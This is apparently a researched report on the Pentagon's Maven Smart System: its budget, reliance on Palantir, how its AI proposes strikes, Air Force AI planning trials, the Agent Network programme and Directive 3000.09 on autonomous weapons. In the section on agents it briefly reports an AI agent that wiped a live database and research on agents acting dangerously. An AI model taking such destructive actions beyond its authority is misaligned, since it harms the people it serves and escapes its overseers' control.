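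Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a wider licence took effect on 1 October. The Marine Corps then opened Maven to all its commands and organisations, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

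The user figures are good evidence that Maven has spread, but weaker evidence that the joint network works. A logistics clerk and a targeting officer each count as one user, and the figures don't measure how many sensors are connected.

Maven's growth also depends on hardware. Mazol described secure computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train AI models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned, contractor-operated data centres. It would include computing power in the main theatres of operation and portable equipment for units at the front.

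Most of the planned money for Maven is in a budget line called Mission Command Applications, which pays for licences, cloud computing, engineers who connect new data sources, and tools that let other companies build applications on Maven. The department planned to spend more than $103 million on the line in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, over eight times the 2026 figure, and it plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the four following years. The total for 2027 to 2031 would be at least $9.5 billion.

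Officials attributed the increase to turning a "rapidly deployed product" into a program of record. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven under the "Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative". Another $60 million would pay for a virtual command centre that people with poor connections could open in a browser. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about either project. The 2027 sum for Maven exceeds the existing contract's ceiling through 2029, so the department would have to raise the ceiling again or use another contract to spend it all with Palantir.

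### What Congress has done with the request

Congress had not approved full-year funding for fiscal 2027 by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee passed its defence spending bill in June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, according to MeriTalk. The bill would provide $1.072 trillion, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*. The Senate was slower, and a draft of its bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was dated 15 November and marked for use in preparing the committee's markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on a bill.

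The Senate draft also almost exactly matches the president's total request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Agreement on the total does not guarantee $2 billion for Mission Command Applications, because the committees can move money between programmes. The annual defence authorisation act, a separate law that sets policy and recommends funding levels, was also unfinished when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed it on 3 September.

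Leaders in both chambers had expected the delay. In August, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reported that they were planning to rely on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government funded and generally holds programmes at the previous year's rate. Mission Command Applications would then be funded at a rate of about $240 million a year, unless Congress made an exception. Air Force officials told GAO that late funding under the 2022 continuing resolution contributed to a six-month delay in awarding contracts for the ABMS data network.

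### What the public documents leave out

Most of the cross-functional team's plans contain classified material, as does the Navy's Project Overmatch, and GAO said the experiments had further successes that it could not describe publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the hundreds of systems now exchange data, or how well the links would work under attack. The network could be better or worse than the public evidence suggests.

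The full cost is also unclear. In 2023 the department had no overall estimate, and adding up the published figures could count some spending twice. For instance, the $1.4 billion request for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025 may already include Mission Command Applications. Some systems, such as radios, also have uses outside joint command, so any total would depend on how much of their cost officials assigned to CJADC2.

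### The dispute over one supplier

After years in which commands built separate tools, basing the joint system on Maven has substantial advantages. Ten systems that each exchange data directly with all the others need 45 links, and every software update can break some of them. If all ten connect to one platform, they need only ten links. Users also see the same picture and need to learn only one set of tools. Pentagon officials want to put command software "onto a single pane of glass", and they expect central funding to bring stricter testing and clearer responsibility for performance. Maven has already replaced several older systems for analysing data.

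Officials from several organisations nevertheless told GAO that the department could become locked in to certain vendors, citing the CDAO's use of one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor. A customer is locked in when it cannot change supplier without substantial cost, rework or inconvenience. This can happen even if every purchase is sensible, because a command trains its staff on the platform, connects its data to it and builds its routines around it, and each step makes leaving harder.

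The supplier can then charge more, and GAO had already found that lock-in can significantly raise the cost of software licences. The large request for 2027 does not prove this has happened with Maven, because the number of users has doubled and the department is buying wider access. But a plan to spend about $2 billion a year until 2031 gives Palantir little reason to fear losing the work.

Reliance on one platform also creates a single point of failure. A faulty update, an intrusion or a dispute with the company could affect many commands at once. The old collection of systems was inefficient, but a fault in one did not necessarily stop the others. If the department retires those systems as Maven replaces them, it loses its fallback.

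The department has tried to keep some competition. In May 2024 the CDAO announced Open DAGIR, which separates the shared infrastructure from the applications that run on it and gives the department a faster way to buy new applications. The Maven budget also includes money for companies other than Palantir to develop applications. The department can therefore replace a poor planning tool without replacing the whole system, but Palantir would still control the underlying platform. The Army's separate network, which runs on Anduril's software, also gives the department some experience with another supplier.

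The House spending bill would require a "modular open systems approach", according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. Under this approach, engineers build a system from parts with open interfaces, so that other companies can supply replacements for any part. The requirement would reduce dependence on Palantir only if it covered software the government licenses as well as equipment it owns. GAO reported in January 2025 that several weapons programmes had not taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the department gave them too little incentive.

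The Air Force hired five companies as equal partners to recommend a design for the ABMS data network, so that no single contractor would determine it. The contracts came six months late, partly because of slow approvals and a late budget, so the delay does not prove that shared design is slower.

The disagreement depends largely on how hard it would be to leave Maven. If the government controls the interfaces and can move its data and working routines to another platform, it can benefit from Maven's integration and still bargain with Palantir. Otherwise, each new user strengthens the company's bargaining position. The department could test this by moving one command's work to a rival product and measuring the time, expense and loss of function.

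## How does the software turn sensor data into a proposed strike?

Maven would be hard to replace largely because of the workflow Palantir has built into it. A user can find a truck in a satellite image, choose a weapon for it, send the order and watch the result, all in one program. Maven uses three kinds of AI. Computer-vision models label objects in imagery, optimisation software pairs weapons with targets, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and draft plans.

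### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) recalled that analysts typically spent 16-hour days searching the feeds for small anomalies. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, conceived the project, according to Lawfare. None of its six founding members was an expert in AI or computer science. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the project's cost at about $70 million. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir became the main industrial partner soon afterwards.

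Detecting objects was only part of the problem. Analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens, so the Maven team sent engineers to sit with military units and build software around their work. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the name "Maven" still covers the whole programme, including its detection models. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results.

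### The launcher on Maven's screen

CSIS based its account on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources are better evidence of what the software can do than of how carefully tired staff use it. The table combines CSIS's account with the approval steps in Air Force doctrine, again using the example of the truck that might be a missile launcher.

| Step | What the software produces | What the user sees | What a person must do |
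|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Images, radar returns, intercepts and reports in compatible formats | A map with layers of data | Connect the sources and know which are old or missing |
| Detection | A label and position for each object | A yellow box around the truck | Confirm or correct the label |
| Fusion | One track built from several reports | One object on the map | Check that the reports concern the same truck |
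| Nomination | A target record with its evidence | An entry among other possible targets | Decide whether the truck is a lawful target worth striking |
| Matching | A ranked list of aircraft and weapons | Time to strike, distance and fuel for each | Choose one or reject them all |
| Approval | The evidence and the chosen option | The proposed strike | Approve or refuse, if they hold engagement authority |
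| Tasking | An order to the unit with the weapon | The order in the same program | Receive, understand and carry out the order |
| Damage assessment | New images of the site | The site after the strike | Judge whether the launcher is out of action |

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's budget papers refer to "thousands of discrete data streams". Cukor said that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Combining the data plausibly saves time, but the resulting map can also mislead. An area without a working sensor may look the same as an area without an enemy, and the user has to know the difference.

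*Detection and fusion.* CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels and that Maven makes this quick. Once an analyst has confirmed the truck, a radar return and an intercepted radio call may seem to come from it too. CSIS does not explain how Maven combines such reports, but tracking software usually compares their positions, times and speeds. If these are close enough, the software joins the reports into a track, a continuing record of one object. It may mistakenly combine two trucks in a convoy into one track, or create two tracks for one truck that disappears under a bridge. A false match is particularly dangerous because three sources appear to agree about one launcher when one of them concerned a different vehicle.

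Nominating the truck means deciding to treat it as a possible target, which triggers the legal checks. Maven can show friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map. But a school that opened last month appears only if someone has recorded it, so a map that shows no civilians is weak evidence that none are nearby.

In the *matching* step, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could make the strike. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a research group that called the old firing process manual and "riddled with inefficiencies", from collecting data to granting permission. The group said the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

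In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user orders the strike from the same screen that shows the options. Whoever holds engagement authority must still approve the strike, and CSIS does not describe how Maven checks for this approval.

After a strike, analysts use imagery again to assess the damage. If the software no longer detects a launcher, the launcher may have been destroyed, smoke may be hiding it, or the truck carrying it may have driven away. An analyst has to determine which of these happened before anyone orders a second strike.

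An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had increased targeting speed tenfold and LLMs a further fivefold. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 staff. The staffing comparison is more useful because it comes from an identifiable unit, but it compares an exercise with a war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. The evidence for speed is reasonable, but CSIS does not give the error rates needed to support the claim about rigour.

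### How each kind of AI goes wrong

A *computer-vision classifier* learns from images that people have labelled. Developers adjust the model until its labels match the human ones, and it then assigns each new object a class, such as "launcher", and a score. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if engineers have checked that such labels are right nine times in ten. The model can fail when a scene differs from its training images, for example because of snow, camouflage, an unusual camera angle or a good decoy. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Newer models may do much better, but a single average would still hide large differences in accuracy between clear desert and snowy forest.

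Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 trucks in a region are launchers. A detector that finds nine of the ten and mislabels only 1% of the others will flag about 109 trucks, of which 100 are harmless. Developers can require a higher score before the software draws a box, but it will then miss more real launchers. The detector still saves a lot of work, since the analyst examines 109 trucks instead of 10,000, but only if the analyst expects most of the boxes to be wrong.

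*Optimisation software* searches for the best combination of choices under rules that people have written. In a simple version of the weapon-pairing problem, staff give each target a value, and the software multiplies that value by the probability that a given weapon will destroy the target. It then picks the set of pairings with the highest total.

Suppose a commander has one missile and one armed drone, and faces a launcher and a radar. The missile has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher and an 80% chance of destroying the radar. The drone's chances are 60% and 30%. If the launcher is worth 10 points and the radar 4, sending the missile at the launcher and the drone at the radar scores 9 + 1.2 = 10.2. The opposite pairing scores 6 + 3.2 = 9.2. If the staff instead judge the radar to be worth 8 points, the totals become 11.4 and 12.4, and the software recommends the opposite pairing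 even though nothing on the battlefield has changed.

Such software usually goes wrong because of poor values, old data or a missing rule, and rarely because of arithmetic. If cloud makes the drone's infrared-guided weapon useless, the 60% figure is wrong, but the software will keep recommending the drone until someone enters the weather data.

*Large language models* (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Palantir connects them to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users ask questions about documents in ordinary language and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told Manson that LLMs could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop plans and find patterns in thousands of detections over time.

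A language model's answers depend on its training text, the documents it receives and the wording of the request. A typical error is hallucination, in which the model invents a fact or source. It can also misread a military acronym or leave a crucial exception out of an otherwise accurate summary. Omissions can be harder to notice than inventions, because the reader would have to know the original report. Giving the model data that people have checked reduces the risk of invention, but the model may still misuse that data.

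Military AI has problems beyond hallucination, which officials sometimes treat as the main one. David Ware, a McKinsey partner, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only generative AI hallucinates, but all AI models have problems with accuracy and bias (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). An error in one step can also carry into the next. If a classifier labels a fuel tanker "launcher", the optimiser can find an excellent weapon for destroying it and an LLM can write a persuasive plan for the strike. Both later steps may work perfectly, so a reviewer who checks only the plan will find nothing wrong.

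Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programmes, wanted to start with narrow uses of AI, where experienced operators already have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This is sensible, but it limits the benefit. Commanders would gain most from help with problems too complex for their staff to solve unaided, but staff would also find it hardest to spot bad answers to those problems.

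### The Air Force trials

The best public measurements come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. In each experiment, programmers from companies and the Air Force's battle laboratory built small AI tools, which military staff tried in simulated battles. None of the published scores is for Maven. A follow-up in May 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), joined several tools together.

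| Trial | Participants | Task | Staff without AI | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | US and Canadian staff | Respond to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Served as the baseline | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Battle management crews, seven software teams | Match a weapon to an identified target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
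| DASH 3, September 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators, seven software teams | Plan operations across several domains | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Air Force and Space Force personnel, seven software teams | Identify an object, match a capability and plan a response | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in that time, on one officer's account |

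In DASH 1, the staff fought one scenario by conventional methods and then a similar one with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force reported that machine errors were "on par with human error". Using the same staff for both runs avoids comparing a strong team with a weak one, but the AI run came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of AI.

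DASH 2 produced the clearest case of plans that were fast but unworkable. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the trials, gave reporters timings from which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the machine produced each plan 400 times faster than people did. Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. This looks more like a missing constraint than a hallucination, the term used in the headline. The distinction matters because engineers can add a rule about cloud, but no single rule stops an LLM from inventing things.

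The Department of War's more favourable account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading one tool's solutions as they appeared would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. So many solutions are useful only if software also discards most of them, in which case the quality of the filter matters more than the number of solutions.

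DASH 3 gave the most impressive scores. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reported that the tools produced plans covering risk, fuel, timing and routes in less than a minute, and that the team observed no hallucinations. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed the limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and given them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The human planners' 48% score therefore came from people doing unfamiliar work under stress, and an experienced joint staff would probably have done better.

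The machine's 97% is the best tool's score, while the human figure is for typical performance. The company behind that tool had put all the briefing data into a consistent form and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. The people running the simulation supplied weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so DASH 3 did not properly test whether developers had corrected the type of error Claude described. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans was one of 13 steps towards an order that forces could carry out.

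MASH addressed part of that gap by linking three tools from different companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied software that passed data between them, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that this proved a "plug-and-play" approach could work. But linking tools also compounds their errors. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. Having a person check the output between steps can raise that figure, but it slows the process. The analysis of MASH was still under way when DefenseScoop reported on it, and the figure of five or six taskings came from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia.

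*Capstone 2025*, held at Nellis Air Force Base from 17 to 21 November 2025, tested tools closer to service, including Maven. Personnel from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps took part, as did Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management* describes two tasks within one scenario. In the first, staff changed air missions already under way as circumstances changed, using Palantir's Target Workbench and a tool for tracking friendly forces. In the second, they found and struck fleeting targets across several domains, using another Palantir tool, Maverick, to help match weapons to targets. The organisers added stronger threats, bad weather, weapon shortages and closed air bases.

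The main concrete result was that engineers enabled Maven to receive J-series messages, a standard format on military tactical data links, so that reports from forces in the field could enter the platform. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron ran the event, said the tools had helped operators decide faster and more accurately. DefenseScoop's account includes no scores, so Capstone is better evidence that the services' systems can exchange data than that AI improved the decisions.

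### What a scripted battle can show

In a war game with scripted data, organisers can give two teams nearly the same problem, time them and check their plans against known facts, which is not possible in combat. They can also expose a basic flaw, such as ignoring the weather, before anyone depends on the tool. The DASH trials are good evidence that software can search through combinations of weapons, routes and fuel much faster than people can.

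But the script also sets the facts of the scenario. In DASH 2, the target had already been identified, so the trial could not measure how often the whole process would have struck the wrong target. A real enemy would place decoys, jam links and change tactics after learning how the software worked. Real data would arrive late or conflict. The sprints used unclassified approximations of military networks and weapons data, so they also left out much of the difficulty of moving information between classification levels.

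Experts can judge a plan "viable and tactically valid" on paper, but whether it would work depends on how the enemy responds. Two-week trials also reveal little about how a staff checks recommendations after months of mostly good ones. Combat provides a real enemy and months of use, but nobody can rerun the battle without the software, and the attacker may never learn who was in a building. Trials would be more convincing if they used an opposing team free to deceive the software, included scenarios the developers had not seen, and published scores for every tool.

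### From answering questions to acting as agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, choosing which data to search or which program to run, rather than answering a single question. For example, an intelligence officer could ask an LLM to summarise last night's reports on launchers. An agent could monitor the reports all night, request a new satellite image when a report mentioned a launcher, run the weapon-matching software and have three strike options ready by morning.

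Hegseth made such agents a priority in his memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Its battle-management project, Agent Network, was to develop and experiment with agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The project had six months to give a first demonstration with its future users. Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange for the forces to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

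The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. This has some merit, since software that spends years in approval may be obsolete when it arrives, but the memorandum doesn't estimate either risk. The benefits of a month's delay for testing are very different for an agent that searches logistics records and one that proposes targets. The 30-day goal also makes earlier test results less useful, because a new model may handle the same instructions differently.

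Maven has already had to prepare for such a change. Anthropic's Claude powered its LLM functions until a dispute over the terms of military use, and DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* reported that the department was preparing to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October 2026. Palantir says its platform can work with many models, which makes replacement technically easier, but users still need to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

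The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its partners include three regional commands, which cover the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller company led by former military and intelligence personnel, supply the technology. The department promised rigorous testing and said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

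That assurance covers only the final choice. If an agent reads 5,000 reports and presents three possible targets, the commander can reject all three but cannot consider a fourth that the agent missed unless someone on the staff looks for it. For people to control the choice, the staff would need to see how the agent narrowed the list and to sample what it discarded. The announcement does not say whether Agent Network allows this.

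Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported a doubt about agents from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argued that an LLM can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, so it cannot reliably solve problems that require more. The argument applies best to a model that answers directly. An agent can work through a problem in more steps or pass the calculation to a conventional optimiser, so the limit is a reason to design the system carefully, but it does not prove that agents cannot plan.

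The other doubt is about control. Illia Pashkov, an AI entrepreneur who thinks agents are already very capable, cited a company whose agent wiped a live database. He said the danger was a confident agent running without a log or a responsible human. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) refers to a growing body of research in which agents built on well-known LLMs behaved unpredictably and dangerously even in harmless settings. This doubt is harder to answer, because an agent that can do more without help can also do more damage before anyone notices. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

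One response is to keep enough human skill in reserve. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS researcher, argues in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that smaller staffs working with AI agents can produce better options faster than large traditional ones, but that people must still be able to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. These aims partly conflict, because a headquarters that relies on agents and cuts its planning staff may no longer have enough people to plan by hand when the networks fail.

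By late 2026 agents were common in the department, but there was little public evidence that they were used in battle management. Stanley told Congress in May that personnel had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service. His examples were agents that search federal law and give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Maven includes a tool for building assistants, and European Command was developing an "agentic" headquarters project with the CDAO. In cyber defence, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" an entire protection team made up of agents, which describes a design rather than a working unit.

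The Pentagon has announced the launch of Agent Network and named the commands involved, but the announcement gives no number of users, error rate or example of an operation. In August 2026 a Pentagon official did not say whether every combatant command could get the latest command-and-control tools through Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On the public record, Maven's detection, mapping and weapon-matching tools are in wide use, while agents that manage a battle from start to finish are still in development.

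## What does Pentagon policy require of human judgement over weapons?

Agent Network proposes strikes, and people choose among them. A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", applies when a weapon chooses its own target. The Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump set a 90-day deadline for another update in the memorandum NSPM-11. The deadline expired on 3 September.

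The Pentagon had released no new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the news agency IANS. No later release is on the public record, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force. NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to sue over the delay. It also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public may never see some of the rules that accompany the update.

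The 2023 directive sets out how the department must design, test and approve autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and a weapon that complies with the directive can still fire without anyone approving the particular shot.

### One standard and three classes of weapon

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons of every class must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. An officer who launches a well-designed weapon without thinking may therefore break the rule on care, even though the designers met the rule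 on design.

The classes depend on who selects the target.

An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It does not have to contain AI. A munition with a simple sensor qualifies if it selects its own target, but a drone with advanced software does not if it attacks only targets that a person selected.

An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it will fire if the operator does nothing.

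A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to impact. A weapon would still be semi-autonomous if the operator chose one truck from a list of three that software had picked from thousands.

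The directive limits the term "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and excludes a type of target. An operator can therefore select "those twelve tanks on the coast road" as a group, but telling a drone to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the drone.

The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (for instance, by wire), or autonomous systems that are not weapons. An unarmed drone that finds a launcher is therefore exempt, but the armed drone that attacks the launcher is covered.

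### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, a process called the senior review. Two of the officials take part both times, and the third changes as the weapon moves from research towards purchase.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
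| Human judgement | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | The design keeps their likelihood and effects low | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
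| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They are supported by a working group made up only of federal employees and serving officers, who come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

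Engineers can build and try out an autonomous prototype without senior approval until formal development begins. In a major programme, that happens at "Milestone B", the decision to turn a proven technology into a product. In other programmes, it happens after a preliminary design review. Using a prototype in operations requires senior approval, because any operational use counts as fielding, even if the department still calls the system a prototype.

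After approval, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. A drone trained to recognise launchers in open desert would probably need a new review before it was used against them in a city, but a routine software update probably would not require one. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which matters for AI because engineers may retrain a model many times a year.

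Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided they select equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting equipment;
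- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer.

None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. The directive still allows such a weapon if it passes the review.

The service that wants the weapon is the first to decide whether an exemption applies. The directive calls for a written record of that decision, and the service can ask the working group for advice. But the three senior officials see only what the services submit, so if a service wrongly classed a weapon as semi-autonomous, they might never see it.

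The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved. The directive neither defines urgency nor sets an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the review and its checklist, not the design standard, the testing rules or the duty to obey the law of war, which are set out elsewhere in the directive. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, now requires the department to report waivers to Congress.

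### Four weapons under the definitions

A pilot picks out an enemy ship on radar and launches a *fire-and-forget missile*, which then steers itself. The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the ship, and it needs no senior review.

Some missiles of this kind switch on their seekers only near the end of the flight and lock on to whatever is there. They remain semi-autonomous if the crew follows tactics that maximize the chance that the chosen ship will be the only target in the seeker's field of view, so their classification depends partly on how the crew uses them. A crew that fired the same missile into a busy strait, hoping it would find a warship, would be using it as an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon this way without the approvals that an autonomous weapon needs.

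An anti-ship missile flying at 700 metres a second covers its last 10 kilometres to a ship in about 14 seconds. A crew that expects several missiles at once may let the ship's air defence system detect, select and fire on targets by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The system is then an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it is exempt from the review because it protects the people aboard from an attack too fast for them to handle. The exemption would not cover a ship that used the same software to hunt patrol boats along a coast, because that is not local defence.

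A *loitering munition that seeks radars* circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source. Israel's Harpy is the best-known example. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar, so it is autonomous and would need both approvals. An abort button would make it operator-supervised but not exempt, because it is used to attack rather than defend. Adding a mode in which the operator picks one known radar would not avoid the review either, because the rule covers weapons that have both autonomous and operator-selected modes.

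The definitions are hardest to apply to a swarm. Suppose an officer sends 20 armed drones against a formation of 12 tanks. The formation fits the directive's wording about specific target groups, so the swarm is semi-autonomous when it leaves. Then the tanks scatter. Seven drive into a town, and five enter a wood where another unit has parked tanks of the same model.

The text does not make clear whether the officer selected twelve particular vehicles or a formation. If the officer selected the vehicles, the drones may pursue them separately for as long as they can tell them apart from others. If the officer selected the formation, the selection lapsed when the formation broke up. However, if the drones lose track of the vehicles in the wood and attack any tank of that model, they are attacking a type of target instead of the selected group, and the drones are doing the selecting. The officer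 also judged the risk to civilians for a column on an open road, and that judgement did not cover seven tanks among houses.

Under a testing rule, a weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. If the officer set the coast road as the boundary, the drones should not follow the tanks into town on their own. With the radio link jammed, they could not get that input, so they would have to break off. An enemy who learned this could defeat the swarm by scattering and jamming, which gives commanders a reason to set wide boundaries from the start.

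### What testers have to show

Every weapon under the directive must pass verification and validation, whether or not it needs the senior review. Verification checks that the weapon matches its specification, and validation checks that it does its job. The weapon also goes through developmental tests while engineers are still working on it, and operational tests in realistic conditions.

Testers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their effects. They also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from how parts interact and that no designer planned. For example, each drone in a swarm of 20 might follow its rules correctly, but the whole swarm might converge on one tank. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram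 it using new data.

Operators need controls that a trained person can readily understand, clear information about what the system is doing, and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgement over the use of force.

After the first operational trials, the department must still check that changes to a weapon have not weakened its critical safety features. It must also test any new operating state, such as a new search mode, under the direction of its chief operational tester. These requirements could slow Hegseth's plan to give forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, if engineers put those models inside weapons.

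The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines success as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

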